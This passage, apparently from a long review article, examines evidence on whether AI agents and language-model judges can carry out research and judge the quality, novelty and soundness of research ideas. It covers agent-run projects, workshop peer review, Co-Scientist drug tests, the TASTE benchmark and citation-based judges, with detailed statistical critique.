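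The agent ran on Claude Opus 4.8. For each question it had six days, $3,000 in model credit, and GPU time. One of the original paper's authors then graded the result as if reviewing for NeurIPS, on a scale from 1 (strong reject) to 6 (strong accept). The persona paper got a 2 and the other got a 1.

The agents' problems began after they had chosen their initial hypotheses, which both graders said resembled their own first approaches. The agents tested these hypotheses on small datasets, some of which they had written themselves, and dropped the most ambitious hypotheses within ten hours. One agent had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. The other tried a few signals from inside the model without success and concluded that no such signal would work, which its grader called "a huge leap". Both agents finished with more than half of their credit unspent.

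The agents also made poor use of criticism. Each could send drafts to AI reviewers, which raised many of the objections that the human graders later made. The agents mostly responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims instead of running a better experiment.

The engineering went much better. The agents ran hundreds of experiments, repaired crashing machines and produced complete papers, although they needed people to fix one software bug, extend the deadline by a day and ask for clearer writing. Kirgis and colleagues had surveyed twelve collaborators before the runs, and nine of the eleven who answered a question about errors expected the agents to get stuck in ones they couldn't resolve. They didn't. The collaborators' median estimate of the chance that a paper would earn at least a weak acceptance was 30%.

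In the Stanford study, capable people carried out the ideas, so a bad result counted against the idea. Here the ideas seemed reasonable but the testing was poor. If an agent reports that an idea failed, the idea may be bad, or the agent may have given up on it after a weak experiment. Before dropping a proposal because of such a report, a laboratory should check how large the test was and whether it could have detected the effect.

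Two rejections are weak evidence of how often agents fail, because two typical human submissions would both be rejected about 60% of the time at the acceptance rate of the 2021 NeurIPS experiment. These results are informative because the scores were very low and the graders gave detailed reasons for them. The graders knew that an AI had written the papers and may have preferred their own approach, but a repeat of one project with a different model, GPT-5.6 Sol, and different software had nearly all the same weaknesses. Kirgis and colleagues plan further tests with newer models, including Opus 5 and Fable 5.

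The agents also received their questions from people, so the test says nothing about whether they could have chosen questions worth asking.

### One paper accepted out of three

Blind peer review avoids the bias of graders who know an AI wrote the paper. Kirgis and colleagues still consider it weak evidence, because the reviewers are often not specialists in the question and because developers can submit many papers and mention only the successes.

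The AI Scientist has passed such a review once. *Towards end-to-end automation of AI research* (Lu, Lu and colleagues, 2026) reports that the team submitted three of the system's papers to a workshop at ICLR 2025, with the organisers' permission. The reviewers knew that some of the 43 submissions came from an AI, but not which ones. Two of the three papers fell short of acceptance. The third received scores of 6, 7 and 6, enough for acceptance, and the team withdrew it as planned.

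The system wrote the papers without human edits, but the team chose which ones to submit. At each stage, people kept the most promising outputs, looking for ideas that suited the workshop, code that did what the idea required, and correct formatting. Lu and colleagues point out that the system would have produced the same papers without this filtering, but among many others. The one-in-three success rate therefore applies only to the selected papers, and the rate for everything the system produced could be much lower.

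The workshop accepted 70% of submissions, so if the three papers had been typical submissions, there would have been a 97% chance of at least one being accepted. The team's own researchers judged that none of the three was good enough for the main conference, which accepted 32%.

The successful paper also reported that its idea did not work, which suited a workshop about methods that had disappointed. The reviewers' approval is evidence that the system can run and describe an experiment, but it doesn't show that it can tell in advance which ideas will succeed.

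### Drugs chosen by experts

In biology, a laboratory test can give a result that doesn't depend on reviewers' opinions of a paper. Google's Co-Scientist is a group of LLM agents that propose hypotheses, debate them and rank them in a tournament. Google DeepMind (2026) announced the system's publication in *Nature* in May 2026.

In one test, researchers looked for approved drugs that might also treat acute myeloid leukaemia, a blood cancer. The American Association for Cancer Research's *Eye on AI* (2026) reports that experts selected the most promising of the system's hypotheses. The researchers then tried five drugs, and three were active against leukaemia cells in the laboratory. In a second test, on liver scarring, experts picked three of the 15 top-ranked proposals, and two of the three reduced the scarring.

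Three successes out of five is encouraging, but the true success rate could be anywhere from about 15% to 95%. More importantly, there was no comparison group, and the experts might have done as well with a list they had drawn up themselves. Also, many drugs that kill cancer cells in a dish never help patients.

In the third test, according to Scripps AI Enablement's *Co-Scientist (Google)*, the system proposed a mechanism of gene transfer between bacteria that researchers at Imperial College London had already discovered but not published. Because the answer already existed, nobody had to select a promising proposal and hope it would work. This is a single case, and its value depends on how much of the answer one could have worked out from the group's earlier papers.

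Google Research acknowledges that experts guided the system in all three tests. Ars Technica's *Two AI-based science assistants succeed with drug-retargeting tasks* (2026) adds that most of the hypotheses had the straightforward form "this drug will work for that disease". Such claims are easier to check than a proposal for a new research direction, and the literature offers many clues about which drugs to try.

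These tests therefore measure how well the system and the experts do together. To find out how much the experts' selection contributes, a laboratory could also test proposals drawn at random from the same list. Telling a 60% success rate from a 30% one with reasonable confidence would take about 40 drugs in each group.

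## Can AI models judge research ideas as well as experts can?

In August 2026, Baig and colleagues in an Anthropic fellowship programme tested whether language models can tell which AI safety proposals experienced researchers prefer. On the 92 pairs of proposals in their benchmark, TASTE, the best of 19 models matched the researchers' choices 60% of the time, while other researchers matched them an estimated 77% of the time. Both figures depend heavily on how the team chose the pairs.

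### Writing the proposals

To make the proposals realistic, Baig and colleagues started from 93 proposals that full-time researchers had written for the fellowship. Claude Opus 4.6 read each one and worked out a question that might have led to it. In one question, a team is defending against prompt injection, an attack that hides instructions in text an AI system will read. The team's defences score well on its benchmarks, but attacks that look nothing like the test cases get through once the system is in use. The team asks what research would help.

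Opus 4.6 then wrote 80 proposals for each question and kept the 20 it ranked highest. An AI agent, with some human feedback, picked three of those, favouring ones that resembled the human-written proposals. This left 135 proposals on 45 questions. All came from one model, and the selection had probably removed many weak ones before any researcher saw them.

### What discussion and confidence added

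Four researchers, working alone, scored the three proposals on each question and rated their confidence as weak, medium or strong. They then split into two pairs, and each pair spent an hour discussing fifteen proposals, and its members revised their scores. Including the solo round, each researcher had about ten minutes per proposal.

Baig and colleagues compared each researcher's preferences with those of the other pair, who had not heard the discussion. This was sensible, because members of the mock NIH panels agreed far more with each other after discussion but no more with other panels.

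| Stated confidence | Agreement with the other pair before discussion | After discussion |
|---|---|---|
| Weak | 56% | 46% |
| Medium | 49% | 42% |
| Strong | 59% | 68% |
| Any | 53% | 49% |

The reported rise from 53% to 68% compares all preferences before discussion with only the strongly confident ones afterwards. Discussion alone did not raise agreement, which fits the NIH result. Agreement among strongly confident preferences rose by nine points. However, there were 60 to 70 comparisons at each stage, so luck could explain a change of that size. The 68% is clearly above the 50% expected by chance.

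Averaging the two partners' original scores, without discussion, gave 57% agreement, so discussion may do more than cancel out random errors. An LLM sorted 129 recorded disagreements by cause. In 32% of them, a researcher had misread the proposal, found it confusing or been unaware of earlier work, which discussion can fix. In another 44%, the researchers expected different experimental results or gave different weight to importance, tractability and novelty. Researchers can still disagree on those points after they understand each other.

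### Keeping the clearest pairs

For the benchmark, Baig and colleagues kept a pair only if one researcher was strongly confident about both proposals and had scored them at least two points apart on the five-point scale. The two proposals could answer different questions. Of the 979 pairs that a strongly confident researcher had scored at least one point apart, only 166 had a gap of two points or more. For proposals on different questions, requiring the wider gap raised agreement from 64% to 79%.

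One proposal appeared in 40 of the 166 pairs, so the team limited each proposal to ten appearances, which left 92 pairs. Outside researchers' scores were tied on seven of these and agreed with the labels on 77% of the other 85. Dropping different pairs to meet the limit could have given any agreement rate from 70% to 82%.

Often no single outside researcher had scored both proposals in a pair, so the team picked a score for each proposal at random from the researchers who had scored it. In their blog post, Baig and colleagues also report 83% agreement on the 50 pairs where another researcher had scored both proposals. But they tested their filters on the same judgements that produced these figures, so the figures may be somewhat high.

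### How the models scored

Each model read the instructions the researchers had received and predicted which proposal a particular researcher had scored higher. The table shows five of the 19 models. The overall score averages a model's results on versions of the test with and without the questions that led to the proposals.

| Judge | All 92 pairs | 74 pairs on different questions, questions shown | 18 pairs on the same question, question shown | The same 18 pairs, question hidden |
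|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 | 60% | 69% | 31% | 47% |
| Kimi K3 | 59% | 66% | 33% | 53% |
| Opus 4.8 | 55% | 59% | 33% | 44% |
| Opus 5 | 51% | 52% | 22% | 39% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 48% | 49% | 28% | 50% |
| Other researchers | 77% | 76% | 82% | not tested |

The lowest score of the 19 was 41%, from Gemini 3.1 Pro. Someone who flips a coin for each of *n* pairs gets a score with this standard error:

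√(0.5 × 0.5 / *n*)

A coin-flipper's score on 92 pairs has a standard deviation of 5.2 percentage points, so it would usually fall between about 40% and 60%. The 19 models averaged 52%, with a standard deviation of 5.1 points, almost exactly the spread expected from 19 coin-flippers. The best of 19 coin-flippers would score about 60% on average, the same as Fable 5. The overall scores therefore give little reason to rank one model above another, or to think that any of them has much skill at this task.

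Fable 5's score of 69% on the 74 pairs of proposals from different questions is better evidence of skill. Random guessing would score that high less than once in a thousand attempts. But Baig and colleagues looked at many models and several subsets, and some proposals appear in up to ten pairs, so the true chance of a lucky result is higher.

The gap between Fable 5 and the researchers is also uncertain. Four proposals appear ten times each. Without the pairs that contain them, 52 pairs remain, on which the researchers' agreement falls to about 70% and Fable 5 scores 62%. A gap of about eight points on so few pairs could easily be due to chance.

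Part of the models' shortfall comes from errors in the labels. Suppose that every researcher picks the proposal most of their colleagues would prefer with the same probability *p*, independently of the others. Two researchers then agree with this probability:

*p*² + (1 − *p*)²

Agreement of 77% implies that *p* is about 87%. A model that always predicted what most researchers would prefer would score only about 87% on TASTE. A model that scored 60% would have predicted the majority's preference about 64% of the time.

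### Order, distraction and more reasoning

Swapping the order of two proposals changed some models' stated probabilities by as much as 25 percentage points. Fable 5's answers moved by only about 4 points, no more than when it judged the same pair again in the same order. Averaging the two orders cancels these shifts, but it doesn't help if the judge has no preference beyond order. A judge that gives a 60% chance to whichever proposal comes first ends up at 50% for both. Models that were more sensitive to order tended to score lower, though with 19 models that pattern is barely distinguishable from chance.

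The models also gave too much weight to how well a proposal answered its question. Suppose the prompt injection team receives one proposal to add recent attacks to its benchmark and another to find out why defences fail on unfamiliar attacks. The benchmark proposal answers the question more directly, but a safety researcher might find the other more valuable. Both people and models had instructions to assume that every proposal answered its question well enough and to judge its content. But when the two proposals shared a question, 42% of the models' explanations were based on it, compared with 5% when the questions differed.

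The question distracted the five models in the table. Hiding it raised their average accuracy by 17 points, or about three of the 18 pairs, but only to 47%, which is no better than guessing.

Fable 5's accuracy rose from 48% at its lowest reasoning effort setting to 60% at its highest, and from 46% to 58% when it scored each proposal separately. No other model improved with more reasoning in both tests. Seeing the researchers' past judgements helped some models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, but made Opus 5 worse. The models often used these examples to guess which techniques a particular researcher liked instead of judging the idea itself.

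### What the labels leave out

Each label in TASTE comes from one confident researcher. Three of the ten researchers supplied 79 of the 92 labels (38 came from one of them), and four supplied none. On 16 pairs, most of the outside scores favoured the proposal that the researcher didn't pick. A model that scores well on TASTE may therefore have learned the taste of a few people.

The filters also removed the hard cases. Over all the pairs that the researchers compared within a question, they agreed with the other pair only about half the time. TASTE therefore shows that models often miss differences that at least one researcher found obvious, but not that a model would do worse than a single researcher at ranking a typical batch of proposals.

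A reader on the forum LessWrong objected that the researchers could discuss their judgements while the models could not. Baig and colleagues replied that a fairer conclusion might be that models do worse than pairs of researchers who have discussed their judgements. They defended giving the models a larger reasoning budget instead of a simulated conversation. Another reader pointed out that ten minutes is a short time for a person to judge a proposal and that the models could not search the web, so both people and models might do better under more realistic conditions.

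Nobody has carried out the 135 proposals, so the 77% measures only how well the researchers agree. If they follow the same mistaken fashion, as Ana and Ben did, a model scores higher by copying their mistake than by avoiding it. In the Stanford study, experts' ratings of written ideas had no detectable relation to the ratings after execution, so a confident expert's label is a weak guide to which project would turn out better.

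### Novelty verdicts that depend on the wording

Developers of idea-generating systems often use a model to judge whether the ideas are new. In *Old Ideas, Novel Problems*, Sternlicht, Shahid and colleagues (2026) tested how much the model's verdict depends on how the question is asked. They took 154 ICLR 2026 submissions that were among the best rated in their areas and whose originality most reviewers had praised and none had disputed. They paired each one with a poorly rated paper from the same area that reviewers had called unoriginal, and separately with an idea that Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote in a single attempt, given only the name of the research area.

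Sternlicht and colleagues assumed that the AI ideas were less novel than those in the best papers. A computer science professor checked this by judging 30 pairs, each with one AI idea and one human idea, without knowing which was which. The professor found the human idea more novel in all 30, including 25 pairs that the strongest model judge had got wrong.

Six models from OpenAI and Anthropic then judged the pairs. One version of the instructions told the model that reviewers at a leading conference had found one idea novel and the other not, and asked which was which. Another version asked which idea was novel without mentioning reviewers. On pairs with an AI idea, this change lowered GPT-5.4's accuracy by 52.6 percentage points, to below 50%, and changed its answer on 55.8% of the pairs.

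Two opposite verdicts on the same pair can't both be right, so the instability doesn't depend on whether the labels are correct. The shorter question pushed GPT-5.4 consistently towards the AI ideas rather than changing its verdicts at random. For accuracy to fall as far as it did, more than half of the pairs must have changed from right to wrong or to a tie, and at most 1.6% can have changed from wrong to right.

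On pairs of human papers, the same change moved GPT-5.4's accuracy by only about 7 points and Claude Opus 4.6's by 21. A developer who tested both judges on human papers would have picked GPT-5.4 as the steadier one, then seen it fail on AI ideas. This matters in practice because developers usually test novelty judges on published papers and then use them on AI ideas.

The wording of the judge's instructions can also decide which idea generator looks better. When Sternlicht and colleagues compared ideas from a stronger and a weaker model of the same family, changing the instructions reversed a quarter to a third of the verdicts on average and moved the stronger model's share of wins by up to 29 percentage points. If a company reports a gain in novelty based on a single set of instructions, the gain may be due to those instructions rather than to better ideas.

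The obvious remedies helped little. Lowering the reasoning effort reduced accuracy by at most 7 points and sometimes improved it. Giving the judge summaries of related papers raised accuracy by up to 16 points for some models but misled others. One judge correctly called a combination of two concepts novel, but dismissed it after reading separate papers on each concept. A judge based on GPT-5.6 Sol that could search the literature without limit cost ten times as much as simpler judges and still did worse than Opus 4.6.

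*Is this Idea Novel?* (Schopf and Färber, 2026), which used a separate benchmark, found that models' explanations closely resembled those of human reviewers, but the models' verdicts on novelty often differed from the reviewers'. Someone who checks only whether a model's explanation sounds expert will therefore accept many wrong verdicts.

### Unsound plans that models approve

Soundness should be easier to judge than novelty because it requires less knowledge of earlier work. In SoundnessBench, models judge a proposal's soundness from its hypothesis and planned experiments alone. Ho and colleagues took 641 of the proposals from papers that reviewers had scored high for soundness and 458 from papers scored low, leaving out papers in between. One proposal from the low-scoring group was to use a new mathematical function between the layers of neural networks and test it only on a simple set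 of handwritten digits.

Given ordinary instructions, the 12 models approved an average of 92% of the sound proposals, but also 74% of the unsound ones. Ho and colleagues then told them to reject a proposal unless it was clearly rigorous. Approval fell to 36% for sound proposals and 20% for unsound ones. The gap was 18 percentage points under the ordinary instructions and 16 under the strict ones, so the strict instructions made the models reject more proposals of both kinds without helping them tell the two apart. GPT-5.4 was the most accurate model under the ordinary instructions, but it rejected every proposal under the strict ones.

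Suppose a laboratory has 100 proposals, of which 20 are sound. With ordinary instructions, an average model would approve about 18 sound proposals and 59 unsound ones. The share of sound proposals would then be 24% among those approved, up from 20% before screening. Strict instructions would raise that share to about 31%, but the model would reject 13 of the 20 sound proposals.

The reviewers had read the full papers, including the results, so they may have spotted faults that nobody could see in the plan. To check this, Ho and colleagues asked 12 machine-learning researchers to judge 327 of the proposals from the plan alone, with one researcher per proposal. The models still approved 65% of the plans that these researchers called unsound.

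These judgements also allow a rough comparison between people and models. The table compares both with the reviewers' labels. The published percentages imply that the researchers agreed with those labels on 260 of the 327 proposals, or 80%.

| Judge of the 327 plans | Approved among sound | Approved among unsound | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machine-learning researchers | 58% | 8% | 50 points |
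| Average of 12 models, ordinary instructions | 84% | 65% | 18 points |
| Average of 12 models, strict instructions | 27% | 16% | 11 points |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, ordinary instructions | 83% | 46% | 38 points |

The researchers were strict, but they separated sound plans from unsound ones much better than the average model and better than Sonnet 4.6, the best model on this measure. Some may have recognised published papers and remembered how they were received, which would inflate the human scores. Ho and colleagues also caution that their expert judgements do not establish how well people can do. These results are still stronger evidence of a human advantage than TASTE's, because they cover more proposals and compare people and models with the same outside verdict.

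The newest models in this test were from early 2026, so later ones may do better, but a larger size alone is unlikely to be enough. In one family of Qwen models, the version with 35 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) rejected 19% of unsound proposals, while the version with 2 billion rejected 31%.

### Which judgements models make better

Models do best when a fault is plain in the text. Ho and colleagues altered 100 sound proposals so that the experiments no longer tested the hypothesis, and GPT-5.4's approval rate fell from 77% to 1%. Gupta and Pruthi found that models usually recognised a copied idea when shown its source, but often missed it when they had to find the source themselves. Models seem much worse at noticing what a plan has left out, such as a missing comparison, or at weighing faults that are real but not fatal.

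AI models are also poor at combining considerations into one verdict. Baig and colleagues asked five models which proposal in each pair was more important, more tractable and more novel. The models' overall preferences closely followed their own ratings of importance, with correlations of 0.56 to 0.83, but those ratings hardly matched the researchers' labels (0.07 to 0.23). Their novelty ratings matched the labels better (0.36 to 0.51), yet had almost no influence on their overall preferences.

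If the ratings follow bell curves, choosing the proposal that a model rated as more novel would match about 65% to 72% of the labels, more than any model's overall verdicts matched. This suggests that some models can detect what researchers value but give it the wrong weight in their verdicts. The pattern comes from the same 92 pairs, so it needs a test on new proposals, and Sternlicht and colleagues' results suggest that different wording could change the novelty ratings.

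Training might correct how models weigh the different qualities of an idea. Bao and colleagues trained a reward model on scientists' ratings, and it predicted new preferences better than chance. Other teams have trained models to predict citations or experimental results. For now, a laboratory could reasonably use a general-purpose model to catch plans whose experiments do not test their hypothesis. Before using a model to rank the remaining plans, the laboratory should repeat the judgements with the order reversed and the question reworded, and check how many verdicts stay the same.

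## Can later citations and publications serve as the verdict?

Reviewers' preferences are an unreliable reference for testing a judge, because reviewers often disagree and may share the same prejudices. Another reference is what researchers later cite and publish. They cite some papers far more than others, and they publish only a few of the ideas a model could have proposed a year earlier. Both records already exist for older work, so a developer can train or test a judge on a huge number of cases without paying experts.

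### Training a judge on citations

Tong and colleagues started with 2.1 million papers posted on the preprint site arXiv by the end of 2024. They paired papers from the same subfield and roughly the same date, because older papers have had longer to collect citations and some fields cite more than others. They kept a pair only if the more-cited paper led by at least 8 citations and by at least 30% of its own total. A pair with 20 and 12 citations qualifies, but one with 100 and 75 does not, because the lead is only 25%. This left 720,341 pairs, 83% of them from physics.

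They then trained several open models to pick the more-cited paper from the two titles, abstracts and dates. The model answers each question eight times, giving its reasoning and a choice, and gets a reward of 1 for a right choice and 0 for a wrong one. Training makes an answer more or less likely according to how it compares with the other seven:

*adjustment* = (reward − average reward of the eight) / standard deviation of the eight rewards

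If six of the eight answers are right, each right answer gets about +0.58 and each wrong one about −1.73. If all eight are right or all are wrong, the model learns nothing from that pair. Tong and colleagues call the trained model Scientific Judge. In one pair from July 2025, it correctly chose a paper on an optimisation algorithm over one on producing training data, on the grounds that general algorithms stay useful for longer.

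The table gives pairwise accuracy on papers that were not in the training data.

| Judge | 1,000 pairs, papers up to 2024 | 904 pairs, papers from 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3, 4 billion parameters, untrained | 58.1% | 64.7% |
| The same model, trained | 77.3% | 80.9% |
| Qwen3, 30 billion parameters, untrained | 69.7% | 71.7% |
| The same model, trained | 82.7% | 83.1% |
| Qwen2.5, 32 billion parameters, untrained | 63.5% | 59.3% |
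| The same model, trained | 81.5% | 73.9% |
| GPT-5.4 | 81.6% | not tested |

An answer counts only if it is right in both orders. Guessing separately in each order would score 25%, while guessing once per pair and keeping that answer would score 50%, so a model can gain points just by becoming more consistent. The untrained 30-billion-parameter model failed on 30.3% of the pairs. If every failure came from changing its answer with the order, it was right in one of the two orders on each of those pairs, and its accuracy with each order counted separately was about 85%. The trained model's accuracy on that measure is between 83% and 91%, so we can't tell how much of the 13-point gain comes from better judgement.

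The trained model beat GPT-5.4 by only 11 pairs in 1,000. Going by the scores for each field, GPT-5.4 got 10 more pairs right in computer science and 2 more in a mixed group of smaller fields, while the trained model got 10 more right in mathematics and 13 more in physics. So the two differed on at least 35 pairs. Even if those were the only differences, luck would produce a split as uneven as 23 to 12 about 9% of the time, and any further differences would make the evidence weaker. The test doesn't show that either model is the better judge, though it is impressive that a fairly small open model can keep up.

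All of these scores come from clear cases. For the main test, Tong and colleagues required a lead of at least 32 citations that was also at least half of the higher count, so a pair with 60 and 35 citations would not qualify. The results therefore provide little evidence about close calls, as with TASTE, where the filters removed the hard pairs.

### What the citation judge has learned

The judge might simply recognise famous people's work. To test this, Tong and colleagues paired papers by the same computer science professor from the same quarter, and separately paired papers on very similar topics. Training still improved the Qwen3 models by 8 to 12 points, so author and topic can't explain the whole gain.

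The judge also did well on measures it had not trained on. The 30-billion-parameter version picked the ICLR submission with the better reviews 88.5% of the time. Each pair set a submission from the top tenth against one from the bottom tenth, with a median gap of 6.1 points on a ten-point scale, so this result need not conflict with the weak link that Cortes and Lawrence found between review scores and citations. The judge also picked the paper with more attention in the news and on social media 86.3% of the time. This result calls for caution, because a paper can attract readers through a fashionable topic or a confident abstract as well as through merit.

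The 2025 test suggests that a citation judge needs updating as research fashions change. The score of Qwen2.5, a model released in September 2024, fell from 82.7% to 70.7% in computer science but only from 79.4% to 77.7% in physics. The newer Qwen3 model, trained on the same pairs, improved slightly in computer science. One explanation is that predicting next year's popular AI papers requires knowing what AI researchers are excited about now. If so, a citation judge will become outdated soonest in the fields that change most quickly.

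The papers in the 2025 test were only about 7 to 18 months old when Tong and colleagues looked up their citations in July 2026. Over such a short period, a judge scores best by favouring papers that gain citations quickly. This counts against highly novel papers, which Wang and colleagues found to be slow to gain citations. Longer periods reduce this bias but don't remove it, since some papers may go largely uncited for decades before they attract attention. Tong and colleagues acknowledge the problem and suggest modelling how citations develop over time.

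The judge was trained on finished papers, which is a more serious problem for anyone judging proposals. Abstracts of finished papers usually report whether the method worked, which a proposal cannot do. When reviewers in the study by Si and colleagues rated the AI proposals, they were too optimistic about whether the methods would work. Tong and colleagues nevertheless used the judge's verdicts to train a model that proposes ideas. They could remove the results from the test abstracts and measure the judge's accuracy again to see how much it relies on them.

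### Matching an idea to a later paper

A proposal has no citations of its own, but a later paper on the same idea might. *HindSight* (Jiang, 2026) scored 200 AI ideas this way. Llama 3.3, an open model, wrote 100 of them with access to papers from before June 2023 and the other 100 from only a topic name. A program then compared each idea with 27,589 AI papers from the following 30 months. It converted each text into a list of numbers, with similar lists for texts on similar subjects, and counted a match when the similarity was at least 0.96 out of 1.

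Every paper gets an impact score:

*impact* = 0.6 × *c* + 0.4 × *v*

Here *c* is the paper's citation count, rescaled so that the most-cited paper gets 1 and the least-cited gets 0, and *v* is 1 if the paper appeared at a leading conference and 0 otherwise. An idea's score is the highest impact score among the papers it matches, or zero if it matches none.

In practice, citations hardly affect the score, which mostly shows whether a similar paper got into a leading conference. A conference paper with no citations scores 0.40, and a paper published elsewhere would need two thirds of the top paper's citations to score the same. The median idea written with access to earlier papers scored 0.403, most likely because it matched a conference paper with about 0.5% of the top paper's citations.

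By this measure, ideas written with access to the literature did much better. Of these, 81% matched a later paper, compared with 42% of the others, and their average score was 2.5 times as high. The direction of the gap is fairly certain, but its size depends on the similarity cut-off. At 0.93, nearly every idea matched a paper and the ratio was 1.1, while at 0.965 it was 3.8. An LLM judge rated the two groups almost the same for overall quality, at 7.44 and 7.40 out of 10.

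Among the ideas written with access to the literature, those that the LLM judge rated more novel were less likely to match a good later paper (a rank correlation of −0.29). The correlation is consistent with two explanations. Jiang concludes that LLMs overvalue ideas that merely sound novel, but a judge that recognised novelty perfectly could also produce a negative correlation, because an idea unlike anything else is less likely to closely resemble a paper published two years later. Some examples support Jiang's explanation. The judge gave 8 out of 10 to a game-theoretic framework for aligning groups of AI systems, which was too vague to match any paper.

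Comparing the same ideas with papers from before June 2023 would also help. If an idea resembles those papers as closely as it resembles later ones, it stayed on a topic that many papers already covered, and its resemblance to the later ones is not evidence of foresight.

### Comparing proposals with a whole field

In IdeaTaste, Zhong and colleagues compare AI agents' proposals with the later output of whole research communities, represented by 11,566 papers from 2026. The comparison covers four areas: machine learning systems, code generation, world models (which predict how an environment will change) and automated research. Each agent has up to 20 steps to search the literature up to 2025 and write one proposal. Some agents are given only their area, while others also get a topic, a list of popular tasks and methods, or access to earlier proposals.

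The first comparison is between the proposals' citations and the papers' citations. The overlap between two documents is the number of works that both cite, divided by the number that at least one cites.

Suppose that the human community publishes two papers. Paper 1 cites works A, B, C and D, and Paper 2 cites E, F, G and H. One AI proposal cites A, B, C and X. It shares three works with Paper 1 out of five in total, an overlap of 0.6. A second proposal cites only A and Y, and its overlap with Paper 1 is one in five, or 0.2. Averaging the best match of each proposal gives 0.4. Seen from the other side, Paper 1's best match is 0.6 and Paper 2 has none, so the average is 0.3. The final score is the harmonic mean of the two averages:

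2 × 0.4 × 0.3 / (0.4 + 0.3) = 0.34

The second average is there to stop a model from scoring well by copying the reading list of one popular corner of the field.

Human papers don't overlap much either. When Zhong and colleagues scored the 2026 papers against each other, the scores were between 16% and 21%, depending on the area. They call this the human level, and the AI proposals averaged about 26% of it. On a second score, which compares the ideas themselves, the proposals averaged 18%.

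The human level is somewhat too high to be a fair target. To find a human paper's closest match, the program searches more than a thousand other papers but usually only 300 proposals. When Zhong and colleagues had two of the models write as many proposals as there were papers, the scores rose only a little. Researchers writing the 2026 papers could also read each other's new work, while the agents could not, so even an excellent human researcher restricted to the 2025 literature might fall short.

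### Shared problems, different methods

For the second score, an LLM summarises each document under five headings: type of contribution, problem, motivation, approach and research plan. Another LLM decides whether two documents agree under each heading. Rare agreements count for more, so each heading has a weight of −log₂ *p*, where *p* is the fraction of human papers that agree with a similar human paper under that heading. In machine learning systems, 28% of papers share a problem with a similar paper and 4% share an approach, which gives weights of 1.8 and 4.6.

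The table shows how often the 2026 papers in that area agreed with each other and with proposals from two models given a topic.

| Compared with | Problem | Motivation | Approach | Research plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Other 2026 papers | 28.3% | 42.6% | 4.0% | 7.2% |
| Llama 4 Scout's proposals | 10.0% | 20.3% | 0.9% | 0.9% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash's proposals | 1.8% | 3.0% | 0.1% | 0.04% |

One shared problem concerns models made up of many small "experts", only a few of which are used for any given word. A device with little memory cannot hold them all and loses time fetching the missing ones. In a 2026 paper, researchers retrained the part of the model that selects experts so that it would reuse recent ones. One AI proposal was to leave the model unchanged and predict from the prompt which experts it would use. Another, from the same AI system, was to retrain the selector, as the researchers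 had done.

Zhong and colleagues conclude that AI systems are better at finding a community's directions than at turning them into concrete methods. As further evidence, they labelled the tasks and methods in DeepSeek's proposals on automated research. When the agents could read earlier proposals, they covered about 95% of the human papers' use of task labels and 91% of their use of method labels, but only half of their use of particular combinations. Even that half overstates the match, because these proposals contained twice as many combinations each as the human papers.

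The conclusion seems right about methods but too favorable about problems. Human papers also share problems more often than methods, so the systems' agreement should be compared with the human level. On problems, DeepSeek reached about 6% of that level and Llama about 35%. A system that works on the right broad tasks but shares a specific problem with so few papers may well be weak at choosing problems.

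### Where the AI ideas cluster

The AI proposals were also less varied than the human papers. In automated research, ten tasks accounted for 94% of the task labels for DeepSeek's agents when they were given no topic, compared with 44% for the human papers. Building a benchmark made up 27% of the agents' method labels, compared with 7% for the human papers. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite presented a new method in at least 99% of its proposals in every area, while human researchers also published measurements, datasets and some theory.

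Much the same happens when LLMs are given summaries of the earlier works that probably inspired a published paper. They tend to look for a missing link between those works and fill it by combining existing methods. Human papers vary more in the kinds of gap they address and in what they contribute. This holds for several models.

In IdeaTaste, when models were given a topic or access to earlier proposals, four of the six produced citations up to three times as diverse as the human community's. But no group of proposals matched the human level of variety in ideas.

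### Does a match only show conformity?

Citations and later publications both depend on what a research community chose to do. A good idea that nobody pursued scores zero under Jiang's method, a limitation Jiang accepts in order to measure real trends. Zhong and colleagues say they use "taste" descriptively and that a high matching score does not imply better research.

In one of their own checks, they compared the 2026 papers on automated research with the literature up to 2025, using the same formula as for AI proposals. The older literature scored 10.3%, compared with 10.5% for the human level and about 2% for DeepSeek's proposals. Someone who submitted the 30,264 older papers as "proposals" would thus almost reach the human level without a single new idea, helped by the number of papers.

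Choosing a model by its matching score would also have meant choosing the one whose proposals expert reviewers rated lowest. Llama 4 Scout, the oldest of the six models, matched the most human ideas, but its proposals received an average overall rating of 22.5 on a scale from 0 to 100. DeepSeek's proposals received the highest average, 46.9. These averages are rough because each model had only 16 proposals, but the gap is large.

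That review was meant to determine whether the unmatched proposals were overlooked opportunities or just weaker ideas. Eleven reviewers assessed 96 proposals and 96 papers from 2026 without knowing which were which. Half of the proposals had a matching paper, and half of the papers had a matching proposal. The scores below run from 0 to 100.

| Documents | Expected success | Feasibility | Overall rating | Judged to be AI-written |
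|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI proposals with a match | 54 | 66 | 39 | 86% |
| AI proposals without a match | 47 | 61 | 38 | 86% |
| Human papers with a match | 69 | 74 | 50 | 41% |
| Human papers without a match | 72 | 76 | 49 | 38% |

Zhong and colleagues read this as evidence that the unmatched proposals are weaker directions. The gap in expected success between AI proposals and human papers is 15 points for the matched documents and 26 for the unmatched ones.

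But the comparison with human papers has two flaws. Reviewers recognised most of the AI proposals, so prejudice against AI could have lowered the scores. They also read each document's abstract, and those of the 2026 papers would normally report results because the work was finished. Reported results make it much easier to believe that a method will succeed, which may be why the AI proposals trailed by 20 points on expected success but by only 4 on presentation.

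Neither flaw affects the comparison between the two groups of AI proposals, whose scores differ little. The unmatched proposals scored about 8 points lower on expected success, which is a third of a step on the reviewers' five-step scale, and about 1 point lower overall. Each group had 96 reviews. If single scores have a standard deviation of about 30 points, the 8-point difference has a standard error of at least 4, so it could be due to chance.

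The review makes it unlikely that the typical unmatched proposal is an excellent idea that researchers overlooked, but it cannot rule out a few exceptions. If one unmatched proposal in fifty were excellent, a sample of 48 would contain about one, which would barely change the average score. The reviewers might also have disliked it, since they belong to the community whose habits are in question, and Bao and colleagues found that scientists prefer ideas close to their own. Individual scores varied widely. One reviewer gave 75 to an unmatched AI proposal and thought it was a human paper, while a real 2026 paper got 25 and was mistaken for AI work. Carrying out the research in a random sample of matched and unmatched proposals would be a much better test than asking for more opinions.

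### When the model has already seen the future

Tests on past work have another weakness, called leakage. If the later papers were in a model's training data, the model can reproduce an idea from them and appear to have predicted it.

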